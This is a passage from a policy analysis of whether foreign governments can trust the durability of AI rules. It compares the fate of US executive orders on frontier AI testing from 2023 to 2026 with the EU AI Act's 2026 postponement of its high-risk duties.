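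A domestic AI rule usually isn't a promise to another country. If a president revokes one, foreign observers may see an ordinary change of policy, as Takei's respondents did when they read about a buildup but not about an earlier pledge. Revoking a rule could do more damage to a country's credibility if the government had presented it abroad as a commitment. However, an American AI rule is most likely to end when a new government breaks its predecessor's promise, and Takei's scenario did not cover that case. Foreign audiences might blame the country, or only the new president.

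Observers also have to recognise that a leader is constrained. Khrushchev apparently paid little attention to American domestic politics during the Cuban Missile Crisis, even though President Kennedy had committed himself on television. Takei, Moon and Imada (2026), in *Audience costs in the eyes of an adversary*, tested whether members of the public are better at recognising such constraints. In October 2025, they asked 1,404 Americans to consider a foreign leader in a dispute over a US military base. In one version the leader threatened to remove the base by force and then did nothing, and in the other the leader made no threat.

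Respondents expected an empty threat to hurt the leader at home. The share who thought the leader's own people would approve was 28.6 percentage points lower after an empty threat than after no threat. But the expected penalty was about as large for a dictator (30.0 points) as for an elected leader (27.1 points), and respondents found threats from the two similarly credible.

Observers who pay so little attention to whether voters can remove a leader might also pay little attention to whether a rule is a statute or an executive order. But the respondents may have been right to treat the two leaders alike. Takei and colleagues cite research suggesting that most kinds of autocracy can punish leaders about as severely as democracies do. The difference between a statute and an order is easier to verify, because anyone can look up who can repeal each.

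### The missing experiment on legal form

Research on legal form has mostly examined what governments do rather than what foreigners believe. Nyarko's survival data, for example, show that treaties outlast executive agreements, but they don't measure whether other countries trust treaties more. *The President and International Commitments* argues that presidents choose treaties partly because they anticipate how other states will react. Its signalling model predicts that presidents will use treaties for agreements with large benefits. The theory is about presidents' choices and assumes that foreign governments understand the signal.

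Some evidence suggests that people respond to another country's domestic regulation. In *Reciprocity and Public Opposition to Foreign Direct Investment*, Chilton, Milner and Tingley ran experiments in the United States and China on foreign companies buying domestic ones. People's opposition to these purchases depended partly on how the buyer's home country treats foreign investors. Similarly, a Chinese citizen might be more willing to accept limits on Chinese AI developers after learning that American developers face limits too. But the experiments tested responses to what foreign rules require, not how durable they are, and foreign investment involves a more direct exchange of access than AI safety does.

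Survey research on AI has addressed different questions. Xiaojun Li's *Public Trust in Global AI Governance Across Geopolitical Rivals* draws on parallel surveys in the United States and China. Respondents in both countries trusted their own government most and the rival's government least. GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, from 2019, tested messages about the dangers of an AI arms race, but only on Americans. Neither study compared durable rules with fragile ones. If people distrust a rival government strongly enough, legal form may make little difference to them, because they may doubt that it would enforce even a permanent statute.

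An experiment on legal form would not be hard to design. Researchers could describe the same American testing requirement to everyone in a Chinese or British sample, but tell half that Congress had passed it and half that the president had ordered it. They could then ask respondents:

- how worried the American government is about AI risk;
- how likely the requirement is to be in force in five years;
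- whether their own government should adopt a similar one.

The first two questions would separate a rule's value as evidence of belief from its value as a promise. The researchers could also explain to half of each group that a new president can revoke an order alone. If legal form mattered only to people who had read the explanation, that would suggest that the public cares about durability but doesn't notice it without being told. Existing experiments can't show whether people notice polarization on their own, because they draw respondents' attention to it.

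Such a study would have to be large. Political conditions changed trust in American protection by around 5 percentage points, and reliably detecting a difference that small takes about 1,600 people in each group. A survey of 150 officials would probably miss any effect smaller than about 23 points.

### From public opinion to official decisions

Officials decide whether to respond to another country's AI rules, and foreign ministries employ people who know how Congress works and can read an executive order. Surveys of the public may therefore underestimate how much legal form matters to these officials. They could also overestimate the importance of general impressions such as polarization, since officials can check who supports a particular rule.

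Public opinion can still influence officials. Peace Research Center Prague's *Does public opinion shape elite preferences on nuclear weapon use?* (2025) describes an experiment on British parliamentarians and on government employees in Britain and the United States. Public support made them more willing to endorse using nuclear weapons first against an adversary that has none. If public opinion can sway officials on a decision that grave, it may also affect whether they trust a foreign AI rule. The influence is probably weaker in China, where leaders don't face competitive elections, but Myrick and Wang cite several studies in which Chinese officials responded to public opinion under some conditions.

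American politicians sometimes tell foreign governments directly how fragile a commitment is. In the interview *Five Questions on Polarization and International Politics*, Myrick (2026) says that presidents increasingly rely on executive agreements and non-binding commitments instead of treaties, and argues that this makes the United States look less reliable in the long run.

Myrick's main example is the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran. While the Obama administration was negotiating it, Republican senator Tom Cotton wrote an open letter to Iran's leaders warning that a later Republican president could easily reverse any agreement. Iran concluded the deal anyway, and the Trump administration later withdrew from it. Iran's leaders may have doubted the warning or decided that a few years of sanctions relief was worth having even if the deal did not last.

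## The US executive order of 2023 and its revocation

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. It was the first American rule to put binding duties on developers of the most advanced AI models. President Trump revoked it less than 15 months later, on the day he took office, and 16 months after that he signed another order about the same kind of model. Foreign governments can therefore compare what they inferred from the original order with what happened next.

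### What developers had to report

Most of the order set tasks for federal agencies, such as studying risks to critical infrastructure. The part that bound companies is short. As printed in the Federal Register (2023), it gave the Commerce Department 90 days to start requiring reports from companies that were developing, or intended to develop, powerful general-purpose models. They had to tell the government about:

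- their current and planned training runs, and how they protected these from sophisticated attackers;
- who held the model's weights, and how they secured them;
- the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to make a model do something dangerous.

Until official guidance on red-teaming was ready, companies had to report the results of any tests of their models relating to biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, influence over real or virtual events, or self-replication.

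The duty initially covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, or more than 10²³ if the training data were mainly biological sequences such as DNA. Anyone with a computing cluster capable of 10²⁰ operations per second also had to report its location and capacity. At full speed, such a cluster would reach the larger threshold in 10⁶ seconds, or just under 12 days. Real training runs are less efficient, but the cluster reports would still have shown officials which sites could produce a covered model within weeks.

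The order did not stop companies from releasing a model, whatever the tests found. *The U.S. Plans to 'Lead the Way' on Global AI Policy* (Raul and Mushka, 2024) mentions commentators who thought that no model then available was large enough to meet the reporting threshold. The immediate burden was therefore mostly paperwork, which even a government with little concern about AI risk might have been willing to impose. But the reports covered plans and security arrangements that companies normally keep secret, and the Commerce Department could change the threshold without asking Congress.

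### A legal basis with an expiry date

Biden could require these reports without a new statute because the order relied on the Defense Production Act. Congress passed the act in 1950, after the Korean War began, to let presidents direct industry for national defence. Raul and Mushka were unsure how courts would treat a challenge to this use of the act.

Most of the act's powers are also temporary. The Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026) notes that the act has had a sunset clause from the beginning. Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog, counts at least 53 renewals and at least two lapses in the last 40 years, from October 1990 to August 1991 and from October to November 2025. In 1953 Congress renewed only three of the act's seven titles and let the other four expire, including those that granted the powers to requisition property and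 set prices.

Since the 2025 lapse, Congress has renewed the act for a few months at a time, moving its expiry date to 30 January 2026, then to 30 September, and then to 11 December. The last extension takes up one sentence of the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026), which also extends laws on grain standards and trade with Haiti. The Senate passed the stopgap package containing it by 90 votes to 6 and the House by 370 to 48, according to GovConWire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts*, and it became law in early September. In the first week of December 2026, the powers behind Biden's reporting duty were due to expire within days.

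The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) describes a House bill that would renew the Defense Production Act for longer, until September 2031. The bill would also narrow one of the act's main powers by letting the president put government contracts ahead of private ones only in a declared emergency. A House committee approved it 41 to 0 in April, but it had no Senate counterpart by mid-August and will lapse in January 2027 unless Congress passes it before then.

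So even if the Democrats had kept the White House in 2024, the reporting duty would have lost its legal basis for several weeks in autumn 2025 and needed three more renewals by the end of 2026. A foreign observer could learn almost nothing about Congress's views on AI from the act's 53 renewals, even though that record looks much safer than the 70% renewal rate in the earlier example, because members were voting to keep munitions and mineral programmes running.

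### How outsiders read the order

Two days after Biden signed the order, Pouget (2023) called it a signal to the international community, and an especially loud one for the EU, in *Biden's AI Order Is Much-Needed Assurance for the EU*. Pouget was then a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank. EU negotiators were trying to finish the AI Act but could not agree on how strictly to regulate advanced general-purpose models. Some member states feared that strict rules would hold back European start-ups such as Mistral AI and Aleph Alpha and favour American companies. They were also less willing to act because they doubted that Washington would ever restrict its own industry.

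Pouget called the voluntary commitments that American companies had made earlier that year "cold comfort to Europeans". The order was a stronger signal because it moved towards enforceable requirements and showed that Washington was willing to restrict American companies. Pouget thought an unconcerned government would have been much less likely to issue the order than to collect voluntary promises.

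Pouget also noted that the order was not legislation, that it could use only powers the government already had, and that a new law from Congress remained crucial. These limits concern how much the order could require. Pouget did not mention that a new president could revoke it, although the next election was a year away.

Pouget's article shows how a well-informed analyst in Washington thought Europeans should read the order, but not how European ministers read it. The EU's negotiators reached a deal within six weeks of the order, but they were already in a hurry because the European elections of 2024 threatened to delay the act by most of a year. Pouget also expected the EU to borrow technical details from the order, and the final text does use training compute to identify the most capable models, with a threshold of 10²⁵ operations. Raul and Mushka note that this threshold entered the text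 after Biden's order, which fits Pouget's prediction but does not prove that the order led the EU to adopt it.

In February 2024, Raul and Mushka treated the order's speed as an American advantage. Within three months of the order, the White House announced that agencies had met every 90-day deadline and that developers of the most powerful systems already had to report. Many of the AI Act's duties would not apply for another two or three years. Biden could move this quickly because he did not need a vote in Congress, but this also meant that his successor could revoke the order without one.

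The order's opponents gave the clearest warning that it might not last. Raul and Mushka refer to a campaign by some in Congress and industry to overturn it or weaken the parts that affected companies. Trump then ran for president on a promise to "repeal Joe Biden's dangerous Executive Order that hinders AI Innovation", quoted in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. A foreign government that believed the promise and thought the election was evenly balanced should have given the order about a 50% chance of surviving January 2025. That is close to the 55% in the earlier invented example, and far below the survival rate of an ordinary executive order.

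### What the revocation removed

Trump's Executive Order 14148 of 20 January 2025 revoked Biden's AI order along with many others. In the Federal Register, the AI order is listed between an order on vaccination rules for federal workers and one on sanctions over violence in the West Bank. The opening section gives reasons for the revocations as a group, including diversity programmes, border policy, inflation and climate policy, but does not mention AI. A foreign reader could learn from Order 14148 that policy was about to change, but very little about how the new administration judged AI risk.

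Trump signed Executive Order 14179, on removing barriers to American leadership in AI, on 23 January 2025. In February, Vice President Vance told a summit in Paris that the AI future "is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety".

Revoking an order ends the president's instructions, but it does not automatically cancel what agencies have done under them. Order 14148 therefore directed two White House advisers to review actions taken under the revoked orders. Order 14179, as published in the Federal Register (2025), started a separate review of every policy, regulation and other action that agencies had taken under Biden's AI order. The parts of Biden's policy fared very differently:

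| Part of the policy | Legal form | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting by large developers | Executive order, using the Defense Production Act | Lapsed when Trump revoked the order |
| Regular quarterly reporting | Proposed agency rule | Commerce proposed it in September 2024 and had not finished it when Biden left office |
| Safeguards for agencies' own use of AI | Guidance from the White House budget office | The office rewrote it in April 2025, keeping some safeguards for high-impact uses |
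| AI Safety Institute | Office in the Commerce Department | Commerce renamed it and changed its focus in June 2025 |
| Testing of models before release | Voluntary agreements with companies | Continued |

If the Commerce Department had issued its proposed rule in final form, revoking the order would not have repealed the rule, and the new administration would normally have needed another round of public comment to repeal it. But the department took more than ten months to publish the proposal, which left too little time to finish the rule before the election.

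The AI Safety Institute, which had tested advanced models and developed ways of measuring their dangers, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Liu (2026), in *How AI's Soft Law Sandcastles Can Become Hard Law Skyscrapers*, describes the change as part of a broader move from AI safety to AI security. The centre continued the work that companies had agreed to. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, have given the government models to test before release since 2024, according to the James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida. The law firm Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* adds Google, xAI and Microsoft to the list.

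The tests, which had no legal force, thus outlasted the mandatory reporting duty, probably because of who wanted each. The companies had agreed to the tests, which imposed little on them, and a government office already had the staff to run them. The reporting duty depended on a president willing to impose it.

Some of what survived the revocation later stopped being visible to foreign governments. In June 2026, the administration reportedly directed the Commerce Department's testing body to stop publishing reports on what leading models can do (Hsiao, 2026, *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push*).

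### The partial return in 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model that was exceptionally good at finding and exploiting software flaws. The White House began work on an order about such models, and some officials publicly compared the system they envisioned to the Food and Drug Administration, which approves medicines before companies can sell them. According to Tech Policy Press, the May 2026 draft ruled out mandatory licensing but would have let developers give the government access to a model up to 90 days before releasing it to other partners.

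Trump cancelled the signing on 21 May. According to PBS, he told reporters that he did not want to hold back America's lead over China and other countries. On 2 June he signed a version that cut the period to 30 days, as Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026).

| | Biden's order of 2023 | Trump's order of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
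| Models covered | Those above a published compute threshold | Those the director of the National Security Agency designates, using a classified test |
| Developers' role | Must report plans, security and test results | May give the government access up to 30 days before release to other partners |
| Dangers the tests address | Biological weapons, hacking, influence operations, self-replication | Hacking |
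| Power over release | None | None, and the order rules out mandatory licensing |

The Commerce Department already had a voluntary testing programme, but the new order put the National Security Agency, an intelligence agency, in charge of deciding which models qualify. Insurance Journal's *Trump Takes Hands-Off Approach to AI Cybersecurity in New Order* (2026) notes that the order gives no specifics on safety testing.

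Ten days later, on 12 June, the administration went much further than either order. The Commerce Department sent Anthropic an "is-informed" letter, which tells a single company that it needs a licence for a particular export. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls the step unprecedented. Anthropic now needed a licence to give any foreign person, including its own foreign employees, access to its Mythos and Fable models. The company withdrew the models from the public entirely, presumably because it could not check every user's nationality.

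The controls lasted 18 days. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced on social media that "the controls in the June 12 letter are withdrawn" (quoted in Fox Business, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). The public version was back online worldwide by 1 July (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). Commerce's general power over exports comes from a statute, so it will probably outlast this administration. But officials used that power through a letter, which they could issue and withdraw without a vote, a public comment period or a court hearing.

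In late June, at the government's request, OpenAI limited the release of its GPT-5.6 model to a small group of partners. The administration approved a broad launch in early July. The left-leaning Center for American Progress argues that these steps amount to a licensing system that is voluntary in name only. It also points out that Biden's order had regulated AI and cloud companies much less. PYMNTS quotes Saif Khan, a former Biden adviser, calling the new system opaque and "almost vibes-based".

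Foreign governments still can't read the rules of this system. On 3 August, the White House said that its voluntary framework was final but did not disclose the document, the testing metrics or a start date (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). The Protect Democracy Project, a nonprofit, sued for the records. In September, the government released 132 pages, which revealed very little, according to Marcus (2026) in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*. In November, it declined to produce key documents despite its agreement with the nonprofit (The Information, *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*).

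This secrecy limits what other governments can learn from the framework. They can see that Anthropic's models were unavailable for 18 days and that OpenAI delayed a launch, but not what level of danger triggers a delay or whether the US government applies the same test to every company. They would also have trouble telling if the administration quietly stopped using the framework.

### Why there is still no federal statute

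Trump's order could not have created a mandatory licensing system. Just Security, a legal journal, argues that such a system would have needed support from an existing statute, which the order did not invoke, or a new law, and that courts would otherwise have quickly blocked it. Congress has not passed such a law.

Federal AI bills are caught in partisan disputes. Liu cites the AI Civil Rights Act, which would require developers to review risks before using AI in areas such as employment and housing. Senator Ed Markey introduced it in 2024 and again in December 2025, but it has never reached a floor vote. Safety rules have also become tied to the question of whether federal law should override state law. In December 2025 Trump ordered advisers to seek a federal statute that would do so. An earlier draft of the order had met opposition in Congress, including from Republicans (Morrison Foerster,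 2025). Legislators who want safety testing may therefore have to accept the loss of state laws to get it.

A lasting law would also give licensing powers to presidents its drafters don't trust. The James Madison Institute and the Center for American Progress disagree about regulation, but both object to a strong power that passes from one president to the next. The institute warns that a well-intentioned regulatory choke point would become a political tool for whichever administration inherits it. The center has a similar worry about the present administration, and wants Congress to give the president only a temporary power to restrict a model, subject to disclosure and judicial review.

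Liu describes an earlier, partly similar failure. In 2012 the Obama administration published a Consumer Privacy Bill of Rights as a voluntary framework and promised to work with Congress to make it law. When the administration released a draft bill in 2015, industry called it excessive, while advocacy groups objected that it was full of loopholes and would override stronger state laws. No member of Congress sponsored the bill.

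However, a voluntary framework can be widely adopted without becoming a statute. In 2013 Obama ordered the government's standards laboratory to write a cybersecurity framework, and the next year Congress confirmed the laboratory's role but kept the framework voluntary. In 2017 Trump required federal agencies to use it, and agencies that implemented it poorly risked cuts to their technology budgets. Companies began to adopt it too, and several states gave legal protection to organisations that followed it. Liu suggests that federal purchasing could similarly lead AI companies to adopt a standard, since they want government contracts. A foreign government might then have reason to expect the standard to last, even though a president could still withdraw the order behind it.

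Some political obstacles weakened in 2026. Transformer's *Trump's AI executive order was inevitable* reports that Senator Ted Cruz, who had long dismissed AI risks, urged Congress to address catastrophic risk after Trump signed the June order, and that the AI industry's main campaign group began to endorse regulation. In a statement quoted in XPR Media's *Did the US Order Anthropic to Suspend Claude Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic said the government should be able to block unsafe models through a transparent and fair "statutory process". Members of Congress have also introduced a Frontier Act and an AI Kill Switch Act, which the Center for American Progress calls early attempts to address these issues.

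The Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November 2026 and will control them from January 2027. They will then be able to choose which bills reach a vote, hold hearings on the export controls and demand the unpublished framework. But they will still need Republican votes to pass most bills in the Senate, and Trump could veto those that pass. The most likely route may be to attach AI testing provisions to a bill the president needs. This could be a defence bill, or the next renewal of the Defense Production Act if the present Congress passes only another short extension.

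If Congress passed a frontier AI bill and Trump vetoed it, foreign governments would still learn that a majority of legislators wanted binding rules and that his administration did not. They could also expect a statute to be more likely after January 2029, when a new president takes office.

### Does the order's fate make such orders uninformative?

For the EU's purpose in 2023, Biden's executive order had almost no lasting value as evidence of US rules. The hesitant member states wanted to know whether European companies would face strict rules alone, and the answer mattered most in the years when the AI Act applied. Trump revoked the order about two weeks before the act's first prohibitions took effect, so a minister who had dropped an objection because of it would have been relying on a rule that no longer existed.

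The revocation does not weaken the order as evidence of what the Biden administration believed in 2023. The order also left behind things that other governments could use, including a published definition of a frontier model and an institution with testing experience. These outlasted the reporting duty, but they are weak evidence of what Washington intends to do.

Transformer, a publication on AI policy, draws a more hopeful lesson from the events of 2026, which is that sufficiently capable models force governments to respond, whatever their ideology. Trump's administration was very hostile to AI regulation, yet it began testing and restricting models once one could threaten national security. If Transformer is right, foreign governments could worry less about the legal form of American rules, because any president would face the same pressure.

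The return supports this view less strongly the more likely it was for other reasons. Suppose an observer considered capabilities and party politics equally likely explanations of American policy. If capabilities drive policy, the observer expected some federal review of advanced models by mid-2026 with a probability of 80%, and if party politics does, 30%. The June order would then raise the probability of the capabilities explanation from 50% to 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.3), or 73%. But the administration might also have wanted early access to powerful hacking tools, or control over companies it disliked. If these motives raise the 30% to 60%, the probability of the capabilities explanation rises only to 57%.

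The treatment of Anthropic is especially hard to interpret because the Defense Department had been in a legal and political fight with the company since February. Imposing export controls on it may have been politically easier for the administration than taking similar action against a friendly company. The limits on OpenAI are probably better evidence of concern about the technology, because the administration had no comparable quarrel with that company. The restrictions also risked wider harm. *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026), an assessment by the geopolitical analysis firm Stratfor, warned that they threatened to slow American innovation and help Chinese competitors.

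Chinese officials might still see little restraint in the current order and the export controls, because both could protect the United States while increasing its advantage over rivals. The order gives American agencies early access to the most capable hacking models, and the export controls denied those models to foreigners. Biden's reporting duty, by contrast, covered dangers that could harm every country, such as biological weapons and self-replicating models. The two orders should therefore not be counted as evidence of the same concern.

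The capabilities explanation also affects what other governments can infer from a rule. If a dangerous enough model leads both concerned and unconcerned governments to impose tests, observers can't use the tests to tell them apart. Other governments would learn more about the model than about the president. They could still usefully predict that Washington will react to visible dangers, but not how strongly or for how long. Transformer itself warns that Trump could easily change his mind again.

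For 16 months, while models improved quickly, no federal rule required their developers to report anything about catastrophic risks, and the testing that continued was voluntary. The federal government then acted about two months after Anthropic announced Mythos. That may be fast enough when defenders can still patch the software flaws a model has found, but it would be too late if a model's first serious failure could not be undone.

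## The EU AI Act and the delay adopted in 2026

The EU's AI Act is legally much more durable than Biden's order was, because changing it takes the agreement of the Commission, Parliament and the Council. Yet in July 2026 a postponement of a large part of the act took effect, six days before companies would have had to start complying with much of that part. A foreign government that relied on the original dates would have been wrong about when the rules for hiring software and medical devices would apply, but right about the rules for the most powerful AI models.

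### A law that starts in stages

The act entered into force on 1 August 2024, but its duties were to begin on four later dates:

- 2 February 2025 for the bans on eight practices, such as social scoring;
- 2 August 2025 for the duties on developers of general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots;
- 2 August 2026 for most other rules, including those on stand-alone high-risk systems, and for the Commission's power to enforce the duties on general-purpose models;
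- 2 August 2027 for high-risk systems built into products that already need safety checks, such as medical devices.

The act treats AI systems as "high-risk" mainly when they could harm people's health, safety or fundamental rights. The European Commission's examples include software that scores exams, sorts job applications or helps decide who gets a loan, and AI used in robot-assisted surgery. Companies that sell such systems must manage the risks, use suitable data, keep detailed records and make human oversight possible.

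The chapter on general-purpose models deals more directly with catastrophic risk. The act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses a "systemic risk". The developer of such a model must test it, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect it from attackers. The act's preamble mentions chemical and biological weapons, loss of human control and models that copy themselves.

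Late start dates make a law easier to pass, but they also give opponents time to reopen it before anyone has to comply.

### Changing details without a new law

Article 112, the act's review clause, requires the Commission to consider every year whether to change the lists of banned practices and stand-alone high-risk uses. By 2 August 2028, the Commission must also assess whether the act needs new categories of high-risk use or better supervision. By 2 August 2029, it must report on the act as a whole. It must then repeat the 2028 and 2029 reviews every four years. The Commission must propose amendments if it finds them necessary.

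The Commission proposed the postponement outside this schedule, more than two and a half years before the first of the larger reviews was due. Foreign observers can learn from a review clause when officials must look at a law again, but the clause doesn't stop officials from reopening the law earlier.

The Commission can also change some details itself through secondary legislation called "delegated acts". For example, it can add or remove stand-alone high-risk uses under certain conditions, and it can change the 10²⁵ threshold as technology improves. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the law that made the postponement, sets out the current limits on these powers. A delegated act takes effect unless Parliament or the Council objects within three months, which either can extend by another three. Either institution can also revoke the power. The power lasts five years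 at a time but renews automatically unless one of them opposes this, so the arrangement is closer to a review clause than a sunset clause.

Under the EU treaties, Parliament needs a majority of all its members (361 of 720) to object, and the Council needs a qualified majority. Members who abstain or stay away therefore help the Commission. If the Commission raised the compute threshold to 10²⁶, fewer models would fall under the strictest duties, and the change would stand unless opponents could organise one of these majorities. This arrangement is more flexible than the one in the American Risk Evaluation Act, but it makes the threshold less durable than the rest of the AI Act.

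The start dates are outside these powers. To move them, the Commission had to propose a new law.

### From proposal to law in 250 days

The Commission published its proposal, the Digital Omnibus on AI, on 19 November 2025. It gave two main reasons for delaying the high-risk duties. European standards bodies had not finished the technical standards that would help companies comply, and member states had been slow to appoint the authorities that would enforce the rules.

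Laura Caroli, who helped negotiate the original act for Parliament, thought the second reason mattered more. In *First thoughts on the Digital Omnibus*, Caroli (2025) explains that the standards are voluntary and companies can show compliance in other ways, but the law cannot work without national enforcers. The member states were therefore partly responsible for the problem that justified the delay, which their ministers later approved in the Council. An observer abroad would find it hard to tell whether the member states had been unable or unwilling to prepare.

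According to Caroli, the Commission could have proposed changing only the dates, which might have passed in a couple of months. Instead, it put the delay into a wider package, which lawmakers had to finish before the original duties were due to begin on 2 August 2026. Caroli expected a messy procedure with furious lobbying, and noted that Parliament had taken almost nine months just to settle its position on a similar package on sustainability rules. The whole process for the AI package took 250 days.

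| Date | Step | Days since the previous step |
|---|---|---|
| 19 November 2025 | Commission publishes its proposal | – |
| 26 March 2026 | Parliament adopts its amendments | 127 |
| 7 May 2026 | Negotiators for Parliament and the Council reach a provisional deal | 42 |
| 16 June 2026 | Parliament approves the deal | 40 |
| 29 June 2026 | Council approves it | 13 |
| 8 July 2026 | The presidents of both institutions sign it | 9 |
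| 24 July 2026 | It appears in the EU's Official Journal | 16 |
| 27 July 2026 | It enters into force | 3 |

The original act had taken more than three years from proposal to signature. Postponing part of it took about a fifth as long.

Soares (2026), in *EU's AI Act Delays Let High-Risk Systems Dodge Oversight*, reports that by early April 2026 Parliament and the Council both supported moving the high-risk duties to December 2027 and August 2028. They disagreed on other points, including when to ban "nudifier" apps, which make sexual images of real people without their consent. Parliament hoped to start the ban almost immediately, while the Council proposed a date around February 2027. They settled on 2 December 2026.

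The harder dispute concerned products that already have their own EU safety laws. Industry groups wanted to exempt these products from the AI Act. Michael McNamara, Parliament's lead negotiator, warned that shifting AI rules into those laws could amount to deregulation. Mondaq's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reports that disagreement over the list of products delayed a deal expected in late April. The final text removed only machinery from the act's direct scope. The Commission must write equivalent AI requirements into the EU's machinery law, to apply by 2 August 2028.

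Parliament approved the result by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to its press release. It had passed the original act in March 2024 by 523 votes to 46, with 49 abstentions. Fewer than one in ten of the members who took part in the 2026 vote opposed the changes, but more than a quarter abstained. The European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) mentions a letter of 13 May in which the Council promised to accept the negotiated text. The Council's approval on 29 June was therefore largely a formality.

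### What Parliament and the Council refused

Three institutions had to agree on the delay, which changed its terms but did not prevent it. The Commission had asked for a movable start date. If it decided that the standards and other tools were ready, the high-risk duties would begin six months later for stand-alone systems and a year later for products. The latest possible dates were December 2027 and August 2028, respectively. Caroli was surprised that a Commission decision could bring a law's start forward, and pointed out that companies would have a reason to slow down work on the standards.

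The final law sets fixed dates, so the duties may begin later than they would have under the Commission's version. However, foreign governments and companies can read the dates in the statute instead of having to guess when the Commission will act.

Lawmakers also limited some of the proposed cuts:

- The original act required companies to ensure that their staff understood AI well enough. The Commission wanted to replace this with a duty on governments to encourage such knowledge. The final law still requires companies to support training, but they need not guarantee any particular level of knowledge.
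- Some systems used in high-risk areas escape the strict duties because they perform only minor tasks. The Commission wanted to stop requiring companies to register these systems in a public database. Lawmakers kept the requirement but shortened the form.
- The Commission proposed giving AI systems already on the market six extra months to start marking the content they generate as artificial. Lawmakers allowed four.

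Biden's reporting duty, by contrast, ended without any such bargaining.

### What the new dates cover

| Part of the act | Original start | Start under the amended act |
|---|---|---|
| Eight original bans | 2 February 2025 | Unchanged |
| Duties on general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
| Commission's enforcement of those duties | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
| Stand-alone high-risk systems | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
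| High-risk systems built into products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Marking of AI-generated content | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged for new systems; 2 December 2026 for those already on the market |
| National sandboxes, where companies test AI under supervision | 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2027 |
| Ban on AI that makes non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material | None | 2 December 2026 |

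The delay is 16 months for stand-alone high-risk systems and 12 months for those in products. The new ban covers apps designed to make such images. It also covers other systems that can foreseeably and repeatedly produce them, if the company has not taken reasonable safeguards.

The duties on general-purpose models kept their dates, although these models lacked standards too. *AI Act – Implementation timeline* (Marcelin, 2026), a guide from Parliament's research service, notes that the Commission had not even requested standards for them by October 2026 and instead points developers to a voluntary code of practice. If missing standards had been enough to justify a delay, the case for delaying the model duties would have been at least as strong.

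On 2 August 2026 the Commission gained the power to fine developers that break these duties. According to Euronews' *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (2026), this made Brussels the world's top AI regulator. However, models already on the market in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

The amending law also strengthened enforcement, though a foreign observer who read only the headlines about the delay would have missed this. It gave the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, sole responsibility for most AI systems that a company builds on its own model. The office can inspect a company's premises, impose fines and add daily penalties until the company complies.

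Officials who have the power to enforce a duty may still not use it, as with the AI Diffusion Rule in the United States. The US government has objected to European regulation of American technology companies, so the first large case against an American developer will probably be better evidence of European resolve than the start date was.

### Postponing a duty and repealing it

Postponement and repeal both free companies from a duty for now. But a postponed duty begins on the new date unless its opponents win another delay, whereas a repealed duty returns only if its supporters win a new law.

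Suppose there is a 30% chance that the EU institutions can agree on any controversial change to the act before the end of 2027. If they had repealed the high-risk duties, the chance of restoring them by then would be 30%. Because they only postponed the duties, the duties will begin on time unless the institutions agree on another delay, so the chance of an on-time start is 70%. The real gap between repeal and postponement may be smaller, since the institutions have just shown that they can agree on a delay quickly. If the chance of a second delay were 60%, the chance of an on-time start would fall to 40%.

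In the United States, the gap between the revocation of Biden's order and Trump's order on advanced models also happened to last 16 months. Nobody could have known in January 2025 when federal oversight would return, or in what form, whereas European companies already have the text of their duties and know when they should begin.

A delay can still exempt some systems permanently. Under Article 111, the duties do not apply to a high-risk system that reached the market before the start date, unless its design later changes significantly. A company that launches a hiring tool in November 2027 therefore gains more than 16 months. Caroli told Soares that such a tool "may remain outside the AI Act indefinitely". Systems intended for public authorities must still comply by 2 August 2030.

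Under the amending law, a company that has sold one unit of a system before the deadline can use this exemption to keep selling others of the same type and model afterwards. Sergey Lagodinsky, a Green member of Parliament, called the provision a loophole and warned that it encourages companies to launch their riskiest systems early, because those systems are otherwise subject to the most duties.

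The exemption's effect depends on how often companies redesign their systems. If a typical hiring tool gets a significant redesign every three years, the last tools launched before December 2027 will come under the act by the end of 2030, and the exemption will mostly have extended the delay. If companies can keep updating a tool without triggering the duties, the delay will work as a partial repeal. The outcome will depend largely on whether regulators treat replacing the AI model inside a product as a significant redesign.

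The exemption was in the original act, but the delay lawmakers adopted in 2026 let another 16 months' worth of stand-alone systems qualify for it. A foreign government measuring the act's durability should therefore look at how many systems the duties cover as well as when the duties begin.

### Was it a retreat?

Many critics thought so. Armangau (2025) reported in *European Commission proposes delaying full implementation of AI Act to 2027* that experts and members of Parliament regretted the retreat from rules only a year old. In *EU-Parlament und Rat einigen sich auf gelockerte Pflichten für die Industrie*, the digital-rights site netzpolitik.org described the May deal as a softening of the law for industry (Köver, 2026). Caroli rejected the Commission's claim that its amendments were merely technical, because some reopened compromises that negotiators had struggled to reach.

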